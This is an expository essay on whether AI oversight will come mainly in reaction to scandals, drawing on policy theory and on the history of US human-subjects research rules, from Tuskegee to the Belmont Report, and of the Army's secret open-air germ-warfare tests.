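# Whether AI oversight will be built mainly in reaction to scandals

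## How a scandal becomes a rule

Oversight of a risky activity consists of rules that let outsiders check, change or stop a project, and bodies able to enforce those rules. In the United States, oversight of research on human beings developed largely after the public learned of abuses. The Department of Health and Human Services, in *45 CFR 46*, a page of questions and answers on its research regulations, traces the National Research Act of 1974 to "a series of highly publicized abuses in research". The best known was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated for decades. Legislators are now writing rules for AI, and it is an open question whether they too will act mainly in response to scandals.

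Whether oversight follows scandals matters because some harms come to public notice far more easily than others. If legislators act only on exposed harms, hidden harms will lead to no rules, and harms that build up slowly will lead to late ones, which may be worthless if the damage is irreversible. But acting early also has drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, says that early measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible. It calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term borrowed from an international review of AI safety.

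### Scandals and reactive rules

A company's promise to test its own products is not oversight, because no outsider can enforce it. The historian Laura Stark argues that medicine's debate before the 1974 law was less about what the rules should be than about whether government or the profession should control them (summarised in Vanderbilt University, 2023). She sees the same issue in the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023.

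A scandal is the public exposure of conduct that many people judge wrong, even if the conduct is decades old. In *Political Scandal*, Thompson (2000) writes that a scandal involves a transgression, some secrecy, and outsiders who find out, disapprove and say so publicly. Adut's *On Scandal* defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression". Adut notes that most French politicians of the twentieth century relied on illegal funds and that this was no secret, yet hardly anyone raised the matter until the late 1980s. In the 1990s, investigators placed at least 900 elected officials under examination. Adut's account seems the better guide to lawmaking because it allows for wrongs that many people know about but nobody acts on.

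A rule is reactive if a particular past event determined when it passed or what it contains. The event may win an old bill the votes it lacked, or it may supply the facts the drafters work from. An anticipatory rule addresses a harm that has not yet occurred.

A scandal can suggest a new rule or only provide the occasion to pass one, and the US drug law of 1962 appears to include both cases. Thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors prescribed in pregnancy, left some 12,000 babies with severe deformities, according to UMKC's *History of Research Ethics*, a university guide. The US regulator had not approved the drug, and many patients who took it did not know that. Congress responded with the first US statute to require informed consent in drug trials, which directly addressed patients' lack of information. The same statute made manufacturers prove that their drugs work. Nobody had complained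 that thalidomide failed as a sedative, so the disaster seems to have given Congress the occasion to pass this second requirement rather than the idea for it.

Writing on AI policy tends to blur the distinction. For example, *Bridging the Gap* (2021) says that high-profile incidents of discrimination, opacity and surveillance had already "driven policy shifts", including a California law that requires bots to identify themselves, but "driven" could have either meaning.

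### Kingdon's three streams

The most common account of how a problem leads to a law comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run side by side: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. He rejected the view that officials first notice a problem, then devise a solution and then vote on it.

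In an invented example, a coastal state has forty ferries, and harbour records have indicated for years that many of them sail overloaded. The overloading competes for attention with problems in the roads and hospitals. An engineer in the transport ministry has spent six years promoting a bill for yearly hull inspections, but no minister will sponsor it because the governing party relies on donations from ferry owners. The engineer did not write the bill in answer to the overloading, and the donations are unrelated to both. Kingdon writes that each stream "has a life of its own". In the extracts in University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he describes the specialists' world as a "primeval soup", where ideas float about, combine and mostly fade. He calls the years of papers, hearings and amended bills a "softening up".

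Then a ferry capsizes on a holiday weekend and thirty people drown, four months before an election. A problem, a ready proposal and political will now coincide for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. He called people like the engineer policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and resources in a proposal and, as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The engineer tells the minister that inspections will prevent another sinking, and the bill passes in three weeks. But the hull was sound and the ferry capsized because it carried twice its permitted load, so the accident determined when the law passed without shaping its content.

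A proposal has to exist before the scandal because attention moves on before anyone can work out a new one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. An issue can also reach the agenda and still fail. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window into one in which a problem and an idea produce a proposal, and another in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether it passes.

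Public attention also influences legislators more on some issues than on others. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led legislators' attention only when people discussed the economic side of AI, not its ethics. An outcry over an AI harm may therefore move Congress less than its volume suggests.

The inspection law, written in haste, may stay as it is for decades, since nobody has the votes or the attention to reopen it once the window for legislation closes. Lock-in means that a rule's first design persists after the circumstances that shaped it have changed. Bommasani and colleagues describe a technical parallel in the internet, whose early protocols suited a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected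 machines within a day. Prosecutors won a conviction, but the weaknesses remained, and the chance to secure the network's foundations passed as it became more commercial.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count over 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book. They acknowledge that critics find many applications of his framework loose, with key concepts that scholars define differently or never measure. A researcher who starts from a law that passed can nearly always find a policy window for it. Dated drafts and internal memoranda are better evidence of what an event changed.

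### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, but also for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper Birkland co-wrote, give his definition of a *potential* focusing event, which has five parts:

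- it is sudden;
- it is relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest;
- policymakers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously.

The capsized ferry meets every condition. If diesel fumes from the same ferries killed sixty dockworkers over twenty years, twice as many people would die, but not in a single event. Doctors might notice a pattern in the statistics and officials might hear of it later, but the public might never hear of it.

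DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19 did not meet the definition, because it was not sudden, surprising to experts, or confined to one place. It still dominated Congress's agenda. Slow harms can get attention when the numbers climb fast enough, so the dockworkers' case could too, if someone counts the harm.

Birkland includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will change. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings draw intense attention and seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience of a problem rather than after one-off events. In a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland calls the earlier version of his theory "rather mechanistic"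 and argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves.

A scandal only partly fits the definition. The exposure is sudden, but the conduct may have gone on for years, and some officials may have known about it the whole time.

### Four kinds of trigger

Exposed abuses, accidents and near misses can all set off rulemaking. In an exposed abuse, the public learns, often late, that people chose to do something others judge wrong. There is someone to blame, and victims can testify. An accident does harm that nobody intended, and a near miss almost does, as when an overloaded ferry lists badly but rights itself. After an accident or near miss, people usually argue about causes.

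A demonstrated capability shows that something dangerous is now possible, though it has not yet harmed anyone. For example, Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, a result that was relevant to fears of AI-assisted biological weapons. A forecast provides even less evidence, only a model or a chain of reasoning. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, projected that atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise 25 percent by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas.

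Rules can be reactive, following an abuse or an accident, or anticipatory, resting on a forecast. A rule that follows a demonstration or a near miss is a bit of both, because it responds to a real event but guards against a harm that has not happened. Forecasts leave the most time to act but give legislators the least to show voters. They are not unreliable for that reason, since, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

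### Four questions for any case

To find out what an event really contributed to a rule, it helps to ask the same things each time.

1. *Who knew before the public did?* If insiders had known for years, knowledge was not what was missing. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and the first federal regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, came only in 1966. A duty to disclose might have brought action sooner, and might do so for other industries that study their own risks.
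2. *Had anyone already drafted a rule?* An existing draft suggests that the event affected the timing. It does not prove that the draft would otherwise have failed, since some bills are close to passing anyway.
3. *Does the text follow the facts of the event?* A cap on ferry passengers would. Hull inspections do not, whatever their merits.
4. *Which similar risks did it leave out?* The ferry law does nothing about overloaded cargo boats, or about the fumes. An omission of this kind may come from drafters who looked only at the accident, but it may also come from lobbying or from the limits of a legislature's powers, so a gap in a law is not in itself evidence of tunnel vision.

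The second and third questions work best together. If a draft existed before the event and its text doesn't reflect the facts of the event, the event probably changed little except when the rule was adopted. The event shaped the content too if there was no earlier draft and the text closely matches what happened.

### Research on human subjects

Human subjects research obtains data from or about living people through intervention, interaction or identifiable records. Drug trials, interview studies and analyses of named patients' files all count. The American system relies mainly on two safeguards.

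According to UMKC, informed consent requires that a person receive the relevant information about a study, understand it and agree voluntarily to take part. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee usually based at the researcher's own institution, must approve a study before it starts. Under the federal regulations, the board checks, among other things, that the study minimises risk, keeps data confidential and protects vulnerable participants, and it can later suspend or end its approval. Its members are not part of the project but often work for the researcher's employer. A federal office approves each institution's written promise to comply and can investigate complaints, but HHS says the office "depends on" the institutions to keep that promise.

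These safeguards took more than forty years to reach their general form. They began with a war crimes trial, where judges set out ten conditions for ethical research. According to a timeline from Missouri Western, the 1953 policy in the table below was the first US federal policy to protect research participants.

| Year | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Nuremberg Code, with voluntary consent as an essential condition | No force of law |
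| 1953 | Policy of the Clinical Center at the National Institutes of Health | Agency policy |
| 1962 | Drug amendments require informed consent in drug trials | US statute |
| 1964 | Declaration of Helsinki, from the World Medical Association | Professional guidelines |
| 1966 | Surgeon General requires independent review before research begins; origin of the IRB | Policy for Public Health Service grants |
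| 1974 | National Research Act, and regulations that set out IRB procedures | US statute and regulations |
| 1979 | Belmont Report, a statement of three ethical principles | Guidelines |
| 1981 | HHS and the Food and Drug Administration revise their rules in light of the Belmont Report | US regulations |
| 1991 | Common Rule: HHS and 14 other departments and agencies adopt one text | US regulations |

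Independent review had thus been a condition of Public Health Service grants for eight years when Congress wrote it into law.

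## The Tuskegee study, the law of 1974 and the Belmont Report

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of syphilis among Black men around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama. Its doctors enrolled about 400 men who had the disease and, for comparison, about 200 who did not. They wanted to know what untreated syphilis does to the body, so they examined the men at intervals and performed autopsies on those who died.

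The men did not know they were part of an experiment. The doctors told them they had "bad blood", a local expression for various ailments, and passed off purely diagnostic spinal taps as a special treatment. Free meals, rides to the clinic and money for burials kept the men coming back, and the burial money depended on the family agreeing to an autopsy.

At first the doctors could argue that they were withholding little, because the treatment at the time was a long course of toxic arsenic and mercury compounds that few poor farmers could get. That argument no longer held by the end of the 1940s, when penicillin was the standard cure for syphilis. The doctors still kept it from the men for more than twenty years, because treating them would have ended the study.

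They hid none of this from their colleagues. Papers on the study appeared in medical journals from 1936 onwards. The Service called it "The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis in the Negro Male", as quoted by Alabama Daily News, so a doctor who read only that title would have learned that the patients were not being treated. The study fits Adut's account of scandal well, because many people in the profession knew of the wrong for decades and hardly any objected.

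### How the study became public

Peter Buxtun, who interviewed venereal disease patients for the Service in San Francisco, did object, and wrote to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968. In 1969 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the part of the Service that by then ran the study, asked a panel of experts whether to continue it. According to EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, only one panel member argued for treating the surviving patients. The majority thought that treatment would not help them and that the study should continue.

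The panel was similar in form to the committees that Congress would soon require throughout American medicine. A group of professionals considered an experiment on people and approved it, and none of the men in the study took part in the review.

Buxtun then leaked documents to Edith Lederer, a journalist in San Francisco. Her supervisors wanted a reporter in the East to do the research, so she passed the story to Jean Heller. The Associated Press' *50th anniversary* (2022) describes Heller as a 29-year-old and the only woman on the agency's investigative team. According to EBSCO, CDC officials answered Heller's questions frankly, which suggests that they did not think they had anything to hide.

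Heller's report came out on July 25, 1972, and the study ended nearly four months later. Buxtun's complaints inside the Service had achieved nothing in six years. Most of the essential facts were already in medical libraries, and Heller's report mainly brought them to new readers.

### From the exposure to the law

In August 1972 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Public Health Service, appointed an ad hoc panel of nine people from outside the government to examine the study. In October the panel advised the department to end it. In its final report, in 1973, the panel called the study ethically unjustified even in 1932 and found that the men should have received penicillin. It also urged Congress to create a permanent body to regulate federally supported research on people.

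Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee held hearings in February and March 1973. Buxtun and survivors of the study testified, but the senators' interests went far beyond Tuskegee. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009), a history that draws on the National Archives, lists their other concerns as sterilisations at government expense, new drugs and medical devices, and experiments in changing the behaviour of prisoners and mental patients. The subcommittee feared that researchers might disguise such experiments as treatment. Senator Jacob Javits added concerns about organ transplants, genetic manipulation and "mind control".

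Meanwhile, Schrag found, within weeks of Heller's report officials were circulating memos that urged the department to publish formal regulations before Congress imposed its own. Charles McCarthy, a new staff member at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Service's research arm, warned that Congress might otherwise put a separate agency in charge of human experimentation. The officials thought that a guide of December 1971, which they called the "Yellow Book" after its cover, already gave research subjects all the protection they needed. But it was only a booklet, which NIH (1971) offered to the public for 25 cents, and they realised that Congress would want something more substantial.

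The department published its proposal on October 9, 1973. No project that put people at risk could receive a grant or contract from the department unless the applicant's own organisation had reviewed and approved it. The reviewers had to satisfy themselves that:

- the project adequately protected the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the possible benefit to the subject, or the importance of the knowledge, outweighed the risks;
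- the researchers would obtain informed consent by adequate methods.

Since April 1971, the department had required such review for all the research it sponsored. The proposal changed the requirement's legal standing much more than its substance.

The department received about two hundred comments, some asking it to limit the rules to physical risks or to treat medical and behavioural research differently. Officials had little time to respond. McCarthy later conceded that pressure from Kennedy had led the department to skip or rush its usual internal checks, and that the result was "a set of flawed regulations". The department published the final version on May 30, 1974.

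Weeks later Congress passed the National Research Act, by 72 votes to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House, according to the legal scholars Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. President Nixon signed it on July 12, less than a month before leaving office. The Act required anyone who applied to the department's health programmes for a grant or contract for biomedical or behavioural research on people to show that they had an institutional review board. The Secretary of the department had 240 days to write the necessary regulations, most of which already existed.

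### The national board that Congress gave up

The proposals of 1973 had gone much further. Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted a national board to review every planned federally funded medical experiment on people. Kennedy wanted a permanent national commission. Rothstein and Wolf describe a compromise that made the commission a temporary body with less than three years to work.

The department seems to have issued its regulations in exchange for that compromise. Schrag writes that the regulations "succeeded in their main mission", which was to persuade Congress to leave the department in control of its own research. If oversight means that outsiders can check or stop a project, this was a considerable loss, because a permanent board would have placed outsiders above the department whose doctors had run the Tuskegee study. Under the Act, the same department wrote the rules, and the researchers'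 own institutions applied them to individual projects.

The temporary commission could only make recommendations and had no power over any experiment, but the Secretary could not simply ignore its recommendations. The Act gave the Secretary 60 days to publish each one for comment and another 180 days to decide on it. A Secretary who rejected a recommendation had to publish the reasons.

Alexander Capron, a lawyer who later directed a presidential commission on medical ethics, points out in a reply to The Hastings Center essay that the Act also authorised a permanent body, the National Advisory Council, due to start in July 1976. The council would have reviewed the department's rules and advised on changes, but it would have had no power to enforce anything. U.S. Congress made the Secretary its chairman, so the head of the department would have led the group that assessed the department's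 policies. In November 1978 Congress created the presidential commission, with authority to study research across the whole government, and the department's leaders decided they no longer needed the council.

### Twenty years of review committees

Rothstein and Wolf call the Act "a direct response" to the Tuskegee study. This is a common account, and the dates make it plausible. But the Act's main instrument, committee review before research begins, was already more than twenty years old in 1974.

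*The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) is good evidence on this point because it appeared in February 1972, five months before Heller's report, and so was written without hindsight about Tuskegee. Frankel interviewed the officials who had made the policy, and they traced it to the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital that opened in 1953 and admitted healthy volunteers as well as patients. Many of the first volunteers were members of the Brethren and Mennonite churches who objected to the Korean War. They could serve by living at the hospital and taking part in experiments, as the historian Laura Stark explains in an interview with Rubenstein (2012), *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*.

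Medical custom gave officials little help in deciding how much risk a doctor could impose on healthy volunteers, or how much the volunteers needed to know, because they were not patients. On November 17, 1953, NIH issued rules that sent every project with healthy volunteers to a committee, which considered its medical, scientific and ethical merits. The NIH director had the final say. Projects with sick patients went to the committee only if they involved unusual hazard or departed from accepted practice. NIH required written consent only where there was unusual hazard. Officials thought it would be intrusive for administrators to come between doctors and their patients.

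Stark, in *Behind Closed Doors*, identifies this committee as the first ethics review board and traces the spread of such boards to other institutions from 1966. According to a review in Books & Culture, she argues that NIH devised the procedure to protect itself and its researchers from lawsuits. Stark also doubts the story in many training manuals that American research ethics began with the Nuremberg Code, and other historians have found that the code had little effect on US medicine. Frankel adds that NIH considered adopting the code or something similar in the late 1950s but gave up because nobody could devise a single code that suited the whole range of medical research.

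Officials thus wrote the 1953 rules largely in anticipation of trouble, because a new kind of hospital had created new legal and ethical risks.

For some years the rules applied only on the NIH campus. Researchers elsewhere with NIH grants followed their own judgment and whatever their institutions required, which was usually little. In 1960 NIH paid Boston University to find out what these researchers did. The university's law and medicine institute wrote to 86 departments of medicine in 1962 and received 52 answers. Only nine departments had a document on research procedures, and only two of those documents applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms. Federal officials therefore had figures showing how little protection research subjects had ten years before anyone outside medicine had heard of Tuskegee.

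Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, more than two years before Americans learned of the thalidomide disaster. The hearings led to the drug law of 1962, whose consent clause also affected NIH, though NIH does not regulate drugs. NIH officials told Frankel that the debate had shown them how little their own rules offered sick patients, as opposed to healthy volunteers.

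Another worry for James Shannon, who directed NIH from 1955 to 1968, was that a surgeon at a university hospital had transplanted an animal's kidney into a person without consulting anybody. Shannon thought the operation had no chance of helping the patient or producing new scientific information. In late 1963 NIH and the Surgeon General's office began serious discussions about research on people, and Shannon commissioned a study from an NIH official, Robert Livingston. Livingston's group reported in November 1964 that any code NIH wrote would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory", because it implied that NIH had no reason to concern itself with how scientists used its money.

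### The cancer-cell injections and the policy of 1966

In July 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher, and Emanuel Mandel, the director of medicine at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, had 22 patients there injected with live cancer cells. Southam was confident that the injections were harmless and thought that the word "cancer" would upset the patients needlessly, so the doctors told them only that they were going to do something experimental. The case became a scandal when New York newspapers reported it in 1964. The state's disciplinary authorities later found both men guilty of "fraud or deceit" and unprofessional conduct and put them on probation for a year.

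Some of the money had come from the Public Health Service. When a lawsuit followed, the hospital demanded that the Service take over its defence. The Service refused, and the parties settled out of court, but the case left officials uneasy. Frankel quotes a participant at a September 1965 meeting of the National Advisory Health Council who feared that the Service "would look pretty bad" in court if it had no system for spotting such problems.

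That year the council recommended a system like the Clinical Center's for outside researchers. In February 1966 Surgeon General William Stewart announced that the Service would make grants for research on people only if the investigator's "institutional associates" reviewed the project first. In December the Service extended the policy to the behavioural and social sciences, and in 1971 the department applied it to everything it sponsored.

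*Research Policy*, an encyclopedia article, presents the Brooklyn affair as the event that prompted Shannon to act. Frankel's chronology supports only part of this. The serious discussions began in late 1963, before the newspapers had the story, and Shannon's worry about the kidney transplant did not arise from the affair. But the remark at the council meeting shows that the people who had to approve the policy were thinking about the affair. It probably made a plan that Shannon already favoured much easier to adopt, particularly since Livingston's group had just advised against acting.

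The 1966 policy applied to recipients of the Service's grants, so it did not cover the Tuskegee study, which the Service ran itself. In the year Buxtun first complained, the Service began requiring universities to obtain a kind of independent review that its own doctors in Alabama had never undergone.

### Beecher's case for leaving it to the profession

In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of medicine at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article described 22 studies that he considered unethical or questionable. They included the cancer injections and an experiment in which a researcher fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled, reasoning that they were bound to catch the disease anyway. The article appeared four months after the Surgeon General's announcement, though historians often list it among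 the causes of federal review.

Beecher also did not want the government to regulate research. In a 1958 memo to Harvard colleagues, he wrote that the questions were "much too complex" for "rigid rules in most cases". He did insist on consent, and in his 1959 book *Experimentation in Man* he called it unethical to carry out dangerous experiments without the subject's knowledge and permission. But he also argued there that medicine is sometimes too complicated for a patient to fully understand what consent implies. If so, a signature on a form may protect the patient very little. In the 1966 article, he concluded that "the presence of a truly responsible investigator" was a better safeguard than consent. According to Stark, in the article that Vanderbilt University summarises, Beecher and like-minded colleagues wanted a renewed commitment to professional ethics, with scientists keeping the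 power to judge their own conduct.

Beecher was right that consent is a weak safeguard. The parents of the children at the school had consented, and critics still thought that the researcher had used the children as guinea pigs. But his case for relying on responsible investigators doesn't help a patient whose investigator is irresponsible, and his own examples suggested that such investigators were fairly common in good institutions. Tuskegee is stronger evidence against his argument. The doctors there published their results for decades where the rest of the profession could read them, and in 1969 experts who reviewed the study advised the government to continue it. That review should also trouble defenders of review committees, since a committee of like-minded colleagues may approve what any of them would have done alone.

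### What the exposure changed

Stark thinks legislation had been in preparation for years when the press exposed Tuskegee, and that the exposure spurred lawmakers to pass it. Frankel's account supports this, citing 1968 Senate hearings on a proposed National Commission on Health Science and Society, at which Stewart defended the Service's review policy. The 1974 Act took up a similar subject when it ordered a study of the "ethical, social, and legal implications" of advances in biomedical research.

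The department's own memos are the best evidence that Tuskegee made a difference. In August 1972 officials believed that the Yellow Book was sufficient, but they turned to formal regulations because they feared what an angry Congress might do. Without Heller's report, they would probably have kept their guidelines, and universities would have gone on reviewing research as a condition of their grants. The exposure made that review a legal requirement within two years.

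Tuskegee had much less influence on the content of the regulations and the statute. The regulations repeated a policy that officials had built up from the Clinical Center's rules, for reasons unrelated to Tuskegee. The statute halted only one kind of research, experiments on living human fetuses, unless the aim was to help the fetus survive. That moratorium reflected the dispute over abortion, which had grown fiercer after the Supreme Court's ruling of January 1973. The statute also ordered a special inquiry into psychosurgery (brain surgery to control behaviour or emotions), which, like fetal research, had played no part in the Tuskegee study.

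Even the Act's central requirement, read literally, would not have covered the Tuskegee study. It obliged organisations that applied for grants or contracts to set up a review board, but the Tuskegee doctors worked for the government on the government's own study and did not apply for anything. Only the commission's remit clearly extended to research that the department conducted itself.

Because the department wrote its regulations in a hurry, they also fitted some kinds of research badly. The Act referred to "biomedical and behavioral research", but the regulations applied to all research on human subjects that the department funded, which could include an anthropologist's conversations. Richard Tropp, a department official, later said there had been a general understanding that further negotiation would produce rules suitable for every kind of research. Once the Act had passed, the Secretary's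 office no longer considered the matter urgent, and the negotiation never took place.

### The National Commission's work

The temporary commission, known for short as the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, dealt with both biomedical and behavioural research. The Act gave it eleven members and required that exactly five of them be people who had done such research, so researchers could not form a majority. Kenneth Ryan, a physician from Boston, chaired it. The commission's *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for the Protection of Human Subjects of Research* (1978) lists among the other members Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women, the legal scholar Patricia King, and the ethics teachers Albert Jonsen and Karen Lebacqz.

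Congress had told the commission to deal with fetal research first, within four months, and it submitted *Research on the Fetus* (1975) in July 1975. It then studied research on prisoners, children and patients in mental institutions, who might not be free to refuse. The department published the commission's October 1976 report on prisoners as *Research Involving Prisoners* (1977). The commission also reported on review boards, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978) published those recommendations. Congress extended the commission's life twice, and it finished in September 1978. Its reports on children and prisoners strongly influenced later federal regulations.

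The commission also had to identify the basic ethical principles for research on human subjects. It did so in the Belmont Report, named after the conference centre in Maryland where members met to discuss the principles in 1976. They started with seven principles and reduced them to three with help from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

Congress and the department had regulated research before anyone had settled what the regulations were for, and the commission had to justify them afterwards. Because the rules came first, we can see which of the commission's principles merely explained existing rules and which added to them.

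### The three Belmont principles

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Belmont Report* begins by separating research from medical practice. Practice is meant to help a particular patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research tests a hypothesis and is meant to produce knowledge that applies more generally. Doctors often do both at once, so the commission recommended that a committee review any activity with an element of research. This closed a gap that had worried Shannon in the early 1960s, because the Clinical Center's 1953 rules had largely exempted the treatment of sick patients from review.

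Each principle then leads to a practical requirement.

| Principle | What it asks | Requirement | Already in the department's 1973 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able to | Informed consent | Yes |
| Beneficence | Do no harm; increase possible benefits and reduce possible harms | Weighing of risks and benefits | Yes |
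| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Fair selection of subjects | Not among the tests for approval |

The Tuskegee doctors withheld the facts, so the men could not understand the study or consent to it. The Belmont Report allows researchers to leave out some information if disclosing it would ruin the study, but not to get people to cooperate or to hide risks from them.

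Beneficence requires reviewers to examine the research design as well as the risks. They should ask whether the study needs human subjects, how likely and how serious each harm is, and whether another procedure would achieve the same goal with less risk. Society's interests can count in favour of a study, but the commission gave special weight to the risks and benefits for the subjects. A study of untreated syphilis was hard to justify under this principle once penicillin was available, because the subjects bore all the harm and the knowledge was of little use to patients whom doctors could now cure.

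The Belmont Report applied the principle of justice to the choice of research subjects. It noted that poor patients in hospital wards had once borne most of the burden of research, while private patients received the improved care. It gave Tuskegee as an example, since the study had used disadvantaged rural Black men to investigate a disease that was not confined to them. It concluded that researchers should not choose people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and that a group that bears the risks of publicly funded research should have a fair chance to share in the results.

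The Tuskegee study's clearest mark on the text of the rules is the requirement to select subjects fairly. Consent and the weighing of risks were already in the October 1973 proposal and, in some form, in earlier policies. Fair selection entered the general regulations in 1981, when the department, by then called Health and Human Services, required review boards to ensure that subjects were selected equitably. That was nearly nine years after Heller's report. The lawmakers of 1973 and 1974 were in too much of a hurry to ask why the doctors had chosen those particular men, and the question became a requirement only after a commission had four years to think.

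The principles can also conflict, and the commission did not rank them. It gave the example of prisoners. Respect for persons seems to require that prisoners have the same chance to volunteer as anyone else, but prison life may subtly pressure them to volunteer, and then respect seems to require protecting them. The commission admitted that often the only option is to balance such claims against each other, and in practice the review boards had to do this.

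The Act did not regulate most other research. It asked the commission to study whether people in experiments outside the Secretary's authority needed protection, but did not protect them in the meantime. It did not cover private companies' research unless the drug laws applied, or the work of other federal departments, including the army. The army had for years released bacteria over American cities to test their vulnerability to germ warfare.

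## Secret germ-warfare tests in the open air

The Army's releases of bacteria over American cities grew out of a fear of sabotage. In October 1948 a committee that advised the Secretary of Defense warned that enemy agents could easily spread disease in the United States. It suggested trials with harmless organisms in subways, ventilation systems and water supplies. The Army traces its open-air tests to that advice in a classified history that it wrote in February 1977 and released with redactions 32 years later (U.S. Army, 2009).

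Many of the tests used simulants, which are bacteria or particles that drift through the air like a biological weapon but that the Army considered harmless. The Army told the Senate in 1977 that it had run 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, 80 of them with live bacteria, according to *Of Microbes and Mock Attacks* (2009). The National Research Council's *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997) counts 160 tests with simulants at 66 military and civilian locations in the United States and Canada, so the two totals probably cover different tests.

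Some of the tests closely imitated an attack. In 1965 Army agents walked through Washington's National Airport with sprayers hidden in suitcases. More than 130 of the passengers who breathed in the bacteria there or at a bus terminal travelled on to 39 cities within two weeks. According to PBS, in June 1966 agents dropped light bulbs full of bacteria onto the tracks of the New York subway, and the trains spread the bacteria. The Army concluded that a real attack at rush hour could expose large numbers of people to infectious doses.

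The researchers tried to keep the tests secret from the public. In the subway, they carried false letters about air-quality tests, according to *This is (Not) a Test*, Balcom's history of the programme. In Minneapolis and St. Louis, the Army sprayed a fluorescent powder and told city officials that it was studying smoke screens. The National Research Council found that the Army had picked those cities because they resembled Soviet ones, and that it wanted to know how much of a biological weapon it would need to attack places like Moscow. City officials could not object to this purpose because they did not know about it. Military witnesses later described the tests as purely defensive.

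### San Francisco, September 1950

The first large test took place in San Francisco. From September 20 to 27, 1950, a Navy ship off the coast released fluorescent particles and two kinds of bacteria, *Bacillus globigii* and *Serratia marcescens*. *Serratia* was useful because its red pigment makes it easy to recognise. The Army worked out from samples taken at 43 places that nearly all of the city's 800,000 residents had inhaled at least 5,000 particles.

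On September 29 the first of eleven patients with *Serratia* infections came to Stanford University's hospital, which was then in San Francisco. The hospital's doctors reported in a medical journal in 1951 that the cases occurred over nearly five months, although Smithsonian Magazine says all eleven patients arrived a week after the test. One patient, a 75-year-old retired pipe fitter named Edward Nevin, died when the infection reached his heart as he was recovering from prostate surgery. The doctors, who did not know about the test, had hardly ever seen such infections and could not find the source.

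The timing is the main reason to suspect the Army. The bacteria from all eleven patients also reacted to drugs in the same way, which suggests a single source. Franz, Parrott and Takafuji report in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, a chapter in an Army medical textbook, that *Serratia* infections also increased over the next few years in communities that the Army had sprayed. They add that the military considered this a coincidence, while many civilian doctors blamed the tests.

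But the single source may have been inside the hospital. According to Douglas's *Operation Sea-Spray*, the Army pointed out that all eleven infections followed medical procedures. George Connell of the Centers for Disease Control told the Senate in 1977 that doctors mostly found *Serratia* infections in hospital patients with catheters, and that the organism also occurs in water, sewage and the guts of healthy people. A cloud over the whole city would probably also have caused infections at other hospitals, though doctors there may have missed them.

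The release is a plausible cause of Nevin's death, but the evidence is too weak to establish it, partly because the test was secret. The Stanford doctors looked for a source without knowing about the test, and Balcom notes that the Army never monitored the health of the people it exposed. Mehsen Joseph, who directed Maryland's public health laboratories, told the Senate that better information at the time might have made it possible to trace the source.

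### The exposure and the hearings of 1977

The Army, its contractors and several Secretaries of Defense knew about the tests throughout. Congress approved the budgets but learned little about the work. In August 1950, a few weeks before the San Francisco test, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson instructed officials to tell congressional committees that they could not discuss biological warfare.

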